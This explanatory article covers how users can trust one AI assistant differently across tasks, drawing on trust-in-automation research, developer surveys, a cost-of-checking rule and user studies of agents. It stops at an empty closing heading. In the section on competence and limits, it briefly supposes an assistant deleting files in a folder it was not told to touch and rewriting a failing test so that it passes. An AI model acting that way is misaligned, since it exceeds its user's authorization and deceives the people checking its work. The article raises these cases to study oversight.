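# Trusting One AI Assistant to Different Degrees for Different Tasks, and Adjusting That Trust After Failures

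## What it means to trust one assistant differently for different tasks

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The same assistant can write software, search the web, compose letters and, if its user gives it access, run commands and move files. An assistant that can act in this way is called an agent. These tasks go wrong at different rates and with different consequences, so a user needs to decide how far to trust the assistant for each kind of task. Well before chatbots, researchers spent decades studying how much to trust autopilots, factory controllers and other machines that are usually but not always right. Most of the vocabulary for discussing trust in assistants comes from that work.

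A user who runs a small software business might give one assistant four jobs. It changes code in a project that has automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still works as it should. It researches a question, such as which tax rules apply to a sale abroad, and writes up the answer with citations. It drafts a letter to her landlord. It also deletes old files from a shared drive to free up space.

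A failing test will often reveal a bad code change within a minute, although tests only catch what somebody thought to test for. A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence it's cited for, and the user will only learn that by opening the page. She reads a letter before signing it anyway. Deleting files takes little skill, but she may not discover a mistake until months later, when somebody wants the file back.

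### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the user's expectation that the assistant will do a given kind of task well and within the limits she set. Reliance is acting on that expectation by accepting an output, or letting an action run, without checking it. Trustworthiness is how well the assistant really does the task and keeps to the limits, whether or not anyone has noticed.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine or another person to help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Their definition is one of the most cited in the field. They distinguished trust from reliance because other factors also affect behavior. For example, an operator may trust the automation but leave it off because she doesn't have time to switch it on.

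Neither what people do with an assistant's suggestions nor what they say about it is a safe guide to how much they trust it. Some studies of coding assistants have measured developers' trust by the share of suggestions they accept. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, objected that acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and the possible consequences. If the user in the example approves a code change with little scrutiny at six on a Friday evening, that is weak evidence of what she expects of it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, but shifted their judgments to a similar degree on the advice of either.

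Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI". They argue that trust requires a trustee with good will or commitments, and since a machine has neither, people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI as something they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This dispute matters little to a user deciding what to check, because her expectation about the outcome can be right or wrong whether or not the machine has motives.

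### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also supplied the standard terms for how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, which they call *calibration*. Suppose sixteen in twenty of an assistant's citations support their sentences. If the user expects nineteen to, she overtrusts the assistant, and false claims will end up in her write-up. If she expects only ten to, she distrusts it, and may needlessly do the whole search by hand. Lee and See connect overtrust with misuse and distrust with disuse, and give real examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they could have brought.

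Trust can also be well calibrated by luck. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which matches the assistant's actual performance, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A user who has never opened a cited page may happen to expect the right error rate, but she has no way of noticing when it changes.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 99% of letters, 90% of code changes, 80% of research questions and 60% of file deletions, while its user expects 84%, 83%, 82% and 80%, respectively. Both sets of figures average 82.25%, so her overall trust would appear perfectly calibrated even though she underestimates the assistant's success rate by 15 percentage points on letters and overestimates it by 20 on file deletions.

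*Specificity* describes what a user's trust applies to. When functional specificity is high, she trusts the assistant to perform a particular function ("it is good at changing code in this project, where the tests are thorough"). When it is low, she trusts the system as a whole ("it is good"), so a well-written letter can make her more confident that it will delete files correctly, which is carry-over between tasks. Temporal specificity means that her trust changes with time and circumstance. It should change when the maker replaces the underlying model, or when she asks the assistant to work on a drive whose folders have no obvious order.

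Lee and See argue that high specificity makes trust more likely to match what a particular part of the automation can do at a particular moment. That seems right, but specific trust is harder to achieve with an assistant than with an autopilot. An autopilot has a fixed list of modes, whereas an assistant has a text box, so the user must decide for herself where one kind of task stops and another begins.

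### Competence and respect for limits

A user who trusts an assistant with a task expects it to do the task well (competence) and to do only what the user has allowed (authorization). Suppose the user asks it to delete everything older than five years in one folder. If the assistant misreads the dates and removes recent files, it has failed in competence. If it deletes the right files but then empties a neighboring folder because the drive is still nearly full, it has exceeded its authorization, even though every command worked.

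The same split appears in the code job, where an assistant told to fix the program and leave the tests alone might make a failing test pass by rewriting the test. An assistant that only drafts the letter has little room to overstep, but it has more if it can also send mail.

Earlier work draws similar distinctions. Lee and See write that people trust automation based on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust from moral trust, and point out that a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or ethically aligned yet unreliable. Trusting an assistant to respect limits is closer to moral trust but requires less, because the user only has to predict whether the assistant will stay inside the folder, not judge whether it means well.

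An assistant's competence and its respect for limits are worth judging separately because they need different evidence. A hundred good letters show that the assistant can write letters, but almost nothing about whether it respects limits, because drafting a letter rarely gives it a chance to cross one.

### Why one level cannot fit

A user has reason to trust an assistant more for some tasks than for others if its ability varies between them, and she can't rely on instinct to adjust that trust if different things are hard for the assistant than for her. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that both are true. The researchers, all at Google, assembled 136 small tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an odd formatting rule. They wrote four closely related versions of each, for 544 prompts in total, and kept a task only if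 at least three people out of four could solve its original version. Eighteen models then answered every prompt six times.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also computed a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of a task's four versions four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

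| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times | All sixteen, math and symbol tasks | All sixteen, vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

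Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get sixteen answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try score but reached 92.4%, so its errors do not fall at random. It mostly fails the same few prompts every time and passes the others every time. Averaging over all the models, Kelly and colleagues traced about half of the shortfall to prompts that a model always got wrong and half to prompts that it sometimes got right. A user who asks the same question again can therefore expose an answer that varies, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

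The last two columns matter most for task-specific trust. Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5% of the math and symbol tasks but 69.9% of the vision tasks, so its overall 80.5% understates its reliability on the first and overstates it on the second. In the research job, an assistant that dependably summarizes a report's text may therefore misread the chart on the next page, even though the user sees both as "reading the report".

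Sorting tasks into finer groups helps less than one would hope, because a model's failure on one version of a task only weakly predicted failure on the other versions. For each of the top twelve models, between 61% and 85% of the tasks with any wrong answer had errors in only one of their four versions. In one spatial puzzle, fifteen of the eighteen models failed on the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions produced eleven failures in total.

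The user also can't rely on her own sense of what is hard. People did worst on the math and symbol questions (76% correct) and best on the vision questions (84%), while the models did best on math and symbols (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared, and that order was nearly reversed. Across nineteen narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

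These results come from questions that the researchers chose because at least one model had already failed them. The error rates therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. The selection may also exaggerate how uneven the models are, although sixteen of the eighteen came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The models also worked without tools, whereas an assistant that can run a test suite can catch some of its own mistakes. So 85.8% is not the chance that the user's code change will work. The finding that does apply to her is that a model with a good average can still fail consistently at a particular task, possibly one that looks easy.

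### What a single survey question misses

Surveys have mostly measured trust in AI as a single quantity. Everett and colleagues observe that someone who says she trusts an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that she would rely on it when unsure, that it seems sincere, or just that she uses it. Her answer also doesn't show which task she had in mind or whether the tool deserves her trust.

The best-known figures come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, but only 33% trusted their accuracy. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 46% distrusted it, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's own summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), put trust lower, at 29%. Much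 of this gap between use and trust makes sense if trust and reliance are separate, since a developer can use an assistant all day and check everything it produces. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reported more trust among daily users than weekly users, 49% against 30%. That could be because use builds trust or because people who trust the tools use them more, and the figures don't show which.

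For 2026 the survey changed the answers on offer, and the new ones are much more informative. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 14,304 responses to its question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents:

- 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify the output
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions
- 16.3% trust it for low-risk tasks only
- 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks
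- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions

The remaining 0.5% were unsure or did not use AI tools. Stack Overflow added up everyone who expressed some trust and got 87%. This figure isn't comparable with the previous year's 31%, although Stack Overflow presented it as a huge increase. A developer who doubted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could pick "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed her mind. That answer may not even express trust, because people verify output when they are not prepared to rely on it.

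In the new answers, about four in five respondents make their trust depend on the task or on the chance to check. But each person could choose only one answer, and the user with four jobs could honestly give four. She trusts the code change because the tests verify it, and the letter because the stakes are low. She trusts the research for many purposes but would not rely on it to file a tax return, and she does not trust the assistant to delete files at all.

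Reported use similarly varies by task. Developers who work with AI mainly use it to generate code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This is consistent with task-specific trust but is weak evidence for it, because many developers never work on production systems at all.

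The respondents are not a random sample either. They chose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Better sampling would not solve another problem, which is that none of the 2026 answers distinguishes competence from respect for limits. A developer whose agent writes excellent code but occasionally changes files she told it to leave alone cannot report both facts.

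## How the cost of an error and the chance of undoing it set the level of trust

An assistant saves its user time only if she leaves some of its work unchecked, so she has to decide which kinds of task are worth checking. That depends on the assistant's reliability, but also on how much harm an uncaught error would do and how likely she would be to be able to undo it. Both can differ by a factor of hundreds between two tasks that look alike.

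### When a check pays for itself

Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- p is the chance that the assistant makes a harmful error on the task
- L is the loss if nobody catches that error in time
- d is the chance that a check catches the error in time, if there is one
- c is the cost of the check, which is mostly the user's own time

If she doesn't check, she loses p·L on average. If she does, she pays c every time, and she still suffers the loss whenever there is an error and the check misses it, which costs (1 − d)·p·L on average. Checking is the cheaper option when c + (1 − d)·p·L is less than p·L, which simplifies to:

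**d·p·L > c**

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The table applies the rule to the four jobs from the opening example. All the figures are invented.

| Job and check | Chance of a harmful error (p) | Loss if uncaught (L) | Chance of catching it (d) | Average loss prevented (d·p·L) | Cost of the check (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change: run the tests | 10% | £500 | 80% | £40 | £0.10 |
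| Research for a tax return: open the cited pages | 5% | £2,000 | 80% | £80 | £5 |
| Letter to the landlord: read it | 3% | £40 | 90% | £1.08 | £0.50 |
| Deleting files, no backup: look through the list first | 0.2% | £20,000 | 90% | £36 | £1 |
| Deleting files, with a backup: look through the list first | 0.2% | £50 | 90% | £0.09 | £1 |

Every check except the last saves more than it costs. The assistant is fifty times less likely to do harm when it deletes files than when it changes code, but if there is no backup, checking the deletion prevents almost as much loss as checking the code. An error in the letter would do little harm, but reading it takes only a minute, so that check is worthwhile too. The purpose of a job matters as much as its type. If she asked the tax question out of curiosity and a wrong answer would cost her £5, opening the cited pages would prevent 20 pence of loss and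 cost £5 of her time.

The last two rows describe the same assistant. With a backup, a mistaken deletion costs only the £50 needed to restore the files, so the check prevents just 9 pence of loss on average.

The backup lowers the level of trust she needs before she can sensibly skip the check. It doesn't change how far she should trust the assistant, because she should expect a harmful error once in 500 deletion jobs either way. Solving the rule for p gives a threshold of c/(d·L). Without the backup, she should skip the check only if harmful errors are rarer than about one in 18,000, a rate far too low for her to confirm from experience. With the backup, she can skip it if they are rarer than one in 45.

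The rule works with averages, which won't suit everyone. A small business might not survive losing £20,000, and its owner could reasonably pay for a check that costs more than it saves on average, for the same reason she buys insurance.

### Backups, and checks that come too late

A backup only lowers the loss if it works when she needs it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is corrupt or has expired by the time somebody misses the file. The average loss from a mistaken deletion then rises from £50 to about £1,050, and a check prevents £1.89, so it pays again. With these figures, the check is worth making whenever the backup has more than about a 2.5% chance of failing. The chance could easily be higher than that, because months may pass before anybody wants a file from the shared drive, and a backup that expires after thirty days would be little help by then.

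A check on an action that can't be undone has to come before the action. If the assistant edits code under version control, which is software that keeps every earlier version of a file, she can review the edit the next morning and reverse it. But if it deletes files that have no backup, checking the next morning is too late to recover them.

Checking before a deletion is harder than checking after an edit, because she has to predict what will happen instead of seeing what changed. The instruction "delete everything older than five years" looks right whether or not the assistant has misread the dates. A list of the files it is about to delete, with their dates, would expose the mistake, so the 90% in the table applies only if she sees such a list. If she sees only the instruction, her chance of catching a misread date is close to zero.

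### When software should ask first

An assistant that checks before acting has to stop and wait for an answer. Stopping before every step would make it useless, so somebody has to decide when it should stop. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz described a way to decide this for LookOut, a much simpler assistant he developed at Microsoft Research. LookOut read the email that a user had open and could bring up her calendar or fill in an appointment for her. Because she might not want this, LookOut estimated the probability that she did from the words in the message, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them about scheduling.

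Suppose g is the probability that she wants the action. Compared with doing nothing, acting brings a benefit B if she wants the action and does harm H if she doesn't. Acting is therefore better when g·B is greater than (1 − g)·H, which means when g is above H/(B + H). (Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, but only these two differences affect the threshold.) If an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 80% sure she wants it. If she can easily undo the action, so that the harm is only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold falls to 20%.

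Horvitz then added the option of asking her. A question wastes a little of her time but avoids most of the harm, so it is the best choice when the program is unsure whether she wants the action. As an invented example, suppose the benefit is 10, the harm is 40, the time lost to a question counts as 1, and she always gives the right answer. The program should do nothing when g is below 10%, ask between 10% and 97.5%, and act without asking above that. If an undo button cuts the harm to 2.5, the program can act without asking above 60%.

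The upper limit is another form of the checking rule. The program should ask whenever (1 − g)·H, the chance of an error times the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from asking. Here d is 1, because a user who reads a question about her own wishes will nearly always know the answer.

A modern agent differs from LookOut on that last assumption. Horvitz's probability concerns what the user wants, which is close to the question of authorization. The chance of a harmful error also depends on the agent's competence, which asking for permission doesn't improve. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the old files?", the user can truthfully say yes and still lose this year's accounts because the agent deletes the wrong files.

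When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An assistant with file access can do something similar by moving files to a holding folder that the user empties herself, and one that writes letters can stop at a draft. In both cases the user gets most of the benefit and takes the only irreversible step herself.

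### Students and an agent that sent the email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tested whether users trust the same agent differently from task to task. They recruited 20 undergraduate computer science students at Virginia Tech. All of them had used ChatGPT, but few had much experience with agents. Each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The study used realistic fake documents and a test email account.

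The students did five tasks and rated each one on seven scales from 1 to 5. The scales included how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task, in the order the students did them | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
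| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right file for a graded submission and check for missing materials | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In pairwise comparisons, the students wanted the agent to ask for approval more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with three of the other four tasks, the exception being the schedule. The researchers used a Friedman test to check whether the students' rankings of the five tasks agreed more than they would by chance. They did for both trust (χ² = 16.08, p = .003) and approval (χ² = 34.95, p < .001). On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was .20 for trust and .44 for approval, so the students agreed much more about when the agent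 should ask for approval than about how much to trust it.

The submission check scored 3.80 for trust and 2.40 for approval, about the same as the trivial tasks, even though handing in the wrong file could lose a student her grade. If stakes alone determined trust, it would have scored worst. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes are not enough to make users withdraw trust, and that the email probably scored differently because it can't be undone and another person sees it.

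The timing of the check offers a simpler explanation. The researchers classed both tasks as irreversible, but in the submission task the agent only named a file. Students could still open it before handing anything in, and many wrote that they would double-check it themselves. In the email task, the agent's action was itself the irreversible step, so a check after the agent finished would have come too late.

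The students' ratings of how much they wanted to verify each result by hand fit the checking rule less well. These ratings did not differ significantly between tasks, even though the students clearly distinguished between tasks when deciding whether the agent should ask first. The high-stakes submission check got 3.35, the second-lowest verification rating of the five.

The study has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The sample was small and unusual, with twenty computer science students from one university. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email always second. Unlike the other tasks, the email was irreversible, reached another person and was a social act toward a professor, and the design can't separate the effects of these differences. Separating them would require, for example, an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as deleting a private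 file. This version of OpenClaw also sent messages without showing them first, so participants were partly reacting to that design choice.

The email also scored lowest for success, at 3.70, while nothing else scored below 4.30. Some of the lost trust may therefore reflect a worse result.

### Delegation regret

After the email task, all 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without a preview or a confirmation step, although most thought the message itself was fine. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where the user accepts that the agent did something competently but regrets that it acted without asking. They distinguish it from disappointment after an error and from automation surprise, aviation researchers' term for pilots' confusion when the autopilot does something correct but unexpected.

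Participants also felt a milder delegation regret when nothing left the computer. In the schedule task, eight of the 20 participants were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder without mentioning it.

Delegation regret is a useful concept, but the authors' explanation of it doesn't quite fit their own experiment. They say that the agent exceeded what users would have authorized. But the task was to have it draft *and send* an email, and one student admitted having told it to send the message "once written" and still thought it should have waited. The agent followed her instructions, but she lost the chance to look at the email first, which she may not have known she wanted until it was gone. On this reading, delegation regret is what a user feels when someone else has skipped a check that was worth making. The check was worth making here because previewing an email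 takes a few seconds, which is much less trouble than an awkward message to a professor would cause.

Clearer instructions would help if agents were exceeding the ones they had. But if users give instructions without thinking about the last step, they need a habit, such as asking for a draft whenever the result will go to another person.

The way the question was asked may partly explain the unanimity. After each task the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about it, and an email sent without a preview is an obvious answer. In the final survey, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. None ruled out using the agent. Nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones.

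### When people look and miss the error

The preview the students asked for would protect them only if they noticed what was wrong in it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute*, with sobering results. Their 248 participants worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could only watch.

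People in a pilot study had rated three of the six tasks as relatively risky (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and the other three as less risky (setting an alarm, booking a flight and planning a trip). The plans for the risky tasks all had flaws, and those for the other three were sound. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

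By that measure, between 75% and 97% of each group were calibrated on the low-risk tasks but only 3% to 27% on the high-risk ones. The gap probably arose because most people trusted every plan, which was right only when the plan was sound. Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one. Because every risky task had a flawed plan, the study can't show whether risk itself makes people judge worse.

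The measure is also harsh for the credit card payment, where trusting the flawed plan wasn't foolish because it still led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent ran alone. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan never produced a correct result. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't change the plan trusted it.

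Users who could edit the currency plan rarely fixed it. The share of correct results rose from zero to 10% when the agent then ran by itself, and to 13% when the user also supervised each step. As a rough estimate, users who read this plan caught its flaw about one time in ten, far below the 90% in the invented figures for file deletion. Even a check this unreliable would be worth making on the shared drive with no backup, because it would prevent £4 of loss for £1 of effort. But £36 of the £40 average loss would remain, and a user who thinks of the job as "checked" may not realize that.

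The experiment also showed that people sometimes spoil good work, which the simple rule leaves out. The alarm plan was sound, and the agent got the right result 95% of the time when it planned and acted alone. When people could edit the plan but not supervise its execution, the rate fell to 75%. A full version of the rule would count the damage from needless corrections as well as the time spent checking.

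Supervising the agent's actions worked better than editing its plan, at least for the trip. The agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Step-by-step supervision raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, and no real money was at risk. Current agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't mean people have become better at spotting the ones that remain. He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement". Better models are unlikely to solve this problem.

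### Putting the trust in the tests

Programmers can let other software do much of the checking instead of reading everything closely. In interviews with 26 professional developers in six countries, published in 2026, Scholl, Lammert and Betz found that many trust the means of verification more than the AI. They call this *trust laundering*. The developers check in layers, first testing whether the code does its job, then reviewing whether it suits the overall structure of the program, and then looking at whether it follows good design principles.

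In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects agreed that the importance of a decision should determine how closely to examine the AI's proposal. They were willing to accept proposals on minor decisions without fully understanding them. The participants thought of AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor and ran its code through the same automated tests and quality checks as anyone else's. One described "the same level of distrust" for both.

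These developers now worry less about p in the checking rule and concentrate on d. That makes sense, because they can improve a test suite and can't do much about the model. But the errors that get through depend on both. With the invented figures for the code job, a 10% chance of a harmful error (p) and tests that catch 80% of such errors (d) leave about a 2% chance that a bug survives. If a new model made twice as many errors, about twice as many would survive, and the developer would see the same passing tests as before.

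Extra layers of checking also have diminishing returns. Suppose that reading the code line by line catches half of the bugs that survive the tests and costs £10 of the user's time. If there is a 2% chance that a bug survives the tests, and it would cause a £500 loss, reading reduces the expected loss by about £5, so it isn't worth doing for an ordinary change.

That calculation depends on who wrote the tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and that when the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. An assistant that misunderstands how a discount should work can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the code will pass. If such tests catch only 30% of harmful errors, about 7% of changes that pass will still contain one. Reading the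 code then prevents about £18 of loss, so it is worth the £10 it costs. The user might do better to read the tests, which are usually shorter and show more plainly what the code should do.

Independence matters in the same way when one model reviews another's work. A participant in the focus group liked to "throw the requirements between models around and watch them insult each other". This takes little effort and catches some errors, but few that both models would make.

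Research and writing have no equivalent of a test suite, so the user has to do more of the checking by hand. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) followed 15 researchers as they thought aloud while using such tools. Eleven had to keep verifying the output to re-establish their trust, which never reached a stable level. Ten used the tools only for low-stakes tasks and did the core scientific work themselves. Limiting the tools this way makes sense when errors are likely to be missed and checking takes a lot of work, because it keeps the loss from an error small.

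### Do users really grade trust by task?

In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024). The developers' trust varied with the stakes and complexity of the task. One trusted a tool whose code might not run, "because I can always go back and modify it a little bit". Experienced developers have also been slow to give up control as the tools have become more capable. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, found that they valued agents for speed but kept control of the software's design to protect its quality.

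In practice, how much autonomy people give a coding agent seems to depend more on the person than on the kind of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they give their agents in eleven kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Some differences were in the expected direction. For testing, 53% gave a high level of autonomy (4 or 5), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But the kind of work accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%.

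This counts against the idea that users set trust task by task, though less heavily than it first appears. The 2.1% measures only how far developers agree about which work deserves more autonomy. If one developer lets her agent work unsupervised on tests but watches it on documentation, and another does the reverse, both are setting trust by task, but their choices cancel out in the average. Such differences would fall into the remaining 70.3%, along with measurement error and everything else the survey didn't capture. The categories are also broad. "Testing" covers both running a harmless script and wiping a test database, and the student experiment suggests that people react more to the individual action than to the type of work.

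Two other results are harder to explain away. A developer who gives her agent a lot of freedom could compensate with safeguards, such as restricting what it can access. Wu and colleagues looked for this in 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant associations. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving their agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The checking rule would predict the opposite unless their agents were much more reliable or the actions much safer. These are self-reports from volunteers, and some of the approvals may have been for familiar, harmless commands. Still, the results give little evidence that people automatically become more careful as the stakes rise.

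They do seem to know what would justify more trust. The survey asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 developers gave answers that the researchers could classify. Each of the four categories corresponds to part of the checking rule:

- 66% wanted agents to be more reliable, which lowers the chance of an error
- 35% wanted to see what the agent does and why, which makes errors easier and cheaper to catch
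- 34% wanted limits on what it can access or do, which rules out some of the worst losses
- 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo its mistakes, which reduces the loss from the rest

Reliability ranks first by a wide margin and reversibility last. For destructive actions, a user would often do better to reverse that order. In the file deletion example, the backup made the loss from a mistake 400 times smaller. Without a backup, the assistant's rate of harmful errors would have to fall from one in 500 to one in 200,000 to reduce the average loss as much. The user can't make the assistant that reliable and would struggle to confirm it if it happened, but she can set up a backup and test it by restoring a file.

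## How experience on one task shapes trust in the next

The checking rule needs a value for p, the chance of a harmful error, which a user mostly has to estimate from what she has seen the assistant do. When she first gives it a new kind of task, she has no track record for that kind of task, but she may still have a firm expectation because she has watched the assistant do other things.

### Belief as a count of successes and failures

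The Beta-binomial model is a standard account of how a user's estimate of an assistant's success rate should change with experience. It represents her belief as a tally of α successes and β failures, which can include imaginary results that stand for what she believed before she saw any real ones. Her estimate is α/(α + β). Each success she sees adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

Suppose she expects the assistant to get 80% of its citations right, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen eight successes and two failures. If the next citation is wrong, her tally becomes eight out of eleven and her expectation falls to 73%. If the 80% had rested on eighty successes and twenty failures, the same mistake would have lowered it only to 79%. In general, if the tally holds n results in total, one more result changes the belief by

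**(result − expected success rate) / (n + 1)**

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Even a perfectly rational user can lose more trust from a failure than she gains from a success. Starting from counts of eight successes and two failures, a success would have raised her expectation by about 2 percentage points, whereas the failure lowered it by about 7. She already expected a success, so she would have learned little from one.

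Many people seem to give failures extra weight on top of this. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) adapted the tally so that a success and a failure could add different amounts, and they estimated those amounts separately for each person. Their data came from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 rounds and rated their trust after each round. The model predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most people, a failure counted for more than a success.

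A person who weighs failures more heavily than successes will underestimate a drone's reliability even after long experience with it. If the drone is right 90% of the time and she gives each failure the weight of two and a half successes, her trust will settle at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 2.5), or 78%.

A tally describes learning within one kind of task. It leaves open what a user should start with when she moves to another.

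### An experiment with three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested what people do start with. They recruited 240 American adults online and had each of them do three tasks with one simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers in advance, which let them fix its accuracy on each task:

- 30% at judging whether a sentence was grammatically correct
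- 60% at planning a one-day trip
- 90% at answering questions about pictures that required some everyday knowledge

Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200. The tasks came in all six possible orders, and each task appeared equally often in first, second and third place. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and any answer of their own, so they learned how the AI had done even when they had not relied on it. Users outside the laboratory often don't learn this. For example, someone who writes a letter herself never finds out how good the assistant's letter would have been.

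Before the first round of each task and after every round, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. At the start of each task, they also said what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer was correct, and what it would be if the answer was incorrect. These answers show how large a tally a person has in mind. Someone who starts at 60, and says she would go up to 64 after a correct answer and down to 54 after an incorrect one, is reasoning as if she had already seen nine results. With that number, Biswas and colleagues could calculate how much each later result should have changed her estimate under the Beta-binomial model, and compare this with how much it did change.

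Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but by only about half as much as the model prescribed (0.52 of the Bayesian step, standard error 0.06). This estimate is based on only 3,430 updates because many participants' hypothetical answers were inconsistent or otherwise unusable. Looser inclusion rules gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.49.

For example, someone might start the grammar task with a tally of ten and a belief that the AI is 70% accurate. After three correct answers out of ten, her belief would fall to 50% under the model. If she moves only half as far at each step, she will end at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy. Some of the shortfall may be an artifact, since random noise in the hypothetical answers would make people look slower to learn than they are. But the benchmark is also lenient, because it comes from participants' own statements about how they would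 react.

People's belief that the AI would be right influenced whether they delegated to it. In a logistic regression, which models the odds of a choice, the coefficient on belief was 1.82 (standard error 0.32). A person who thought the AI was 90% likely to be right had about twice the odds of letting it answer as one who put the chance at 50%. If half of the people at 50% delegated, about two-thirds of those at 90% would. When the researchers added participants' confidence in their own ability, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for confidence. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if people compare the AI with themselves and pick whichever seems better.

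### How much belief really carried over

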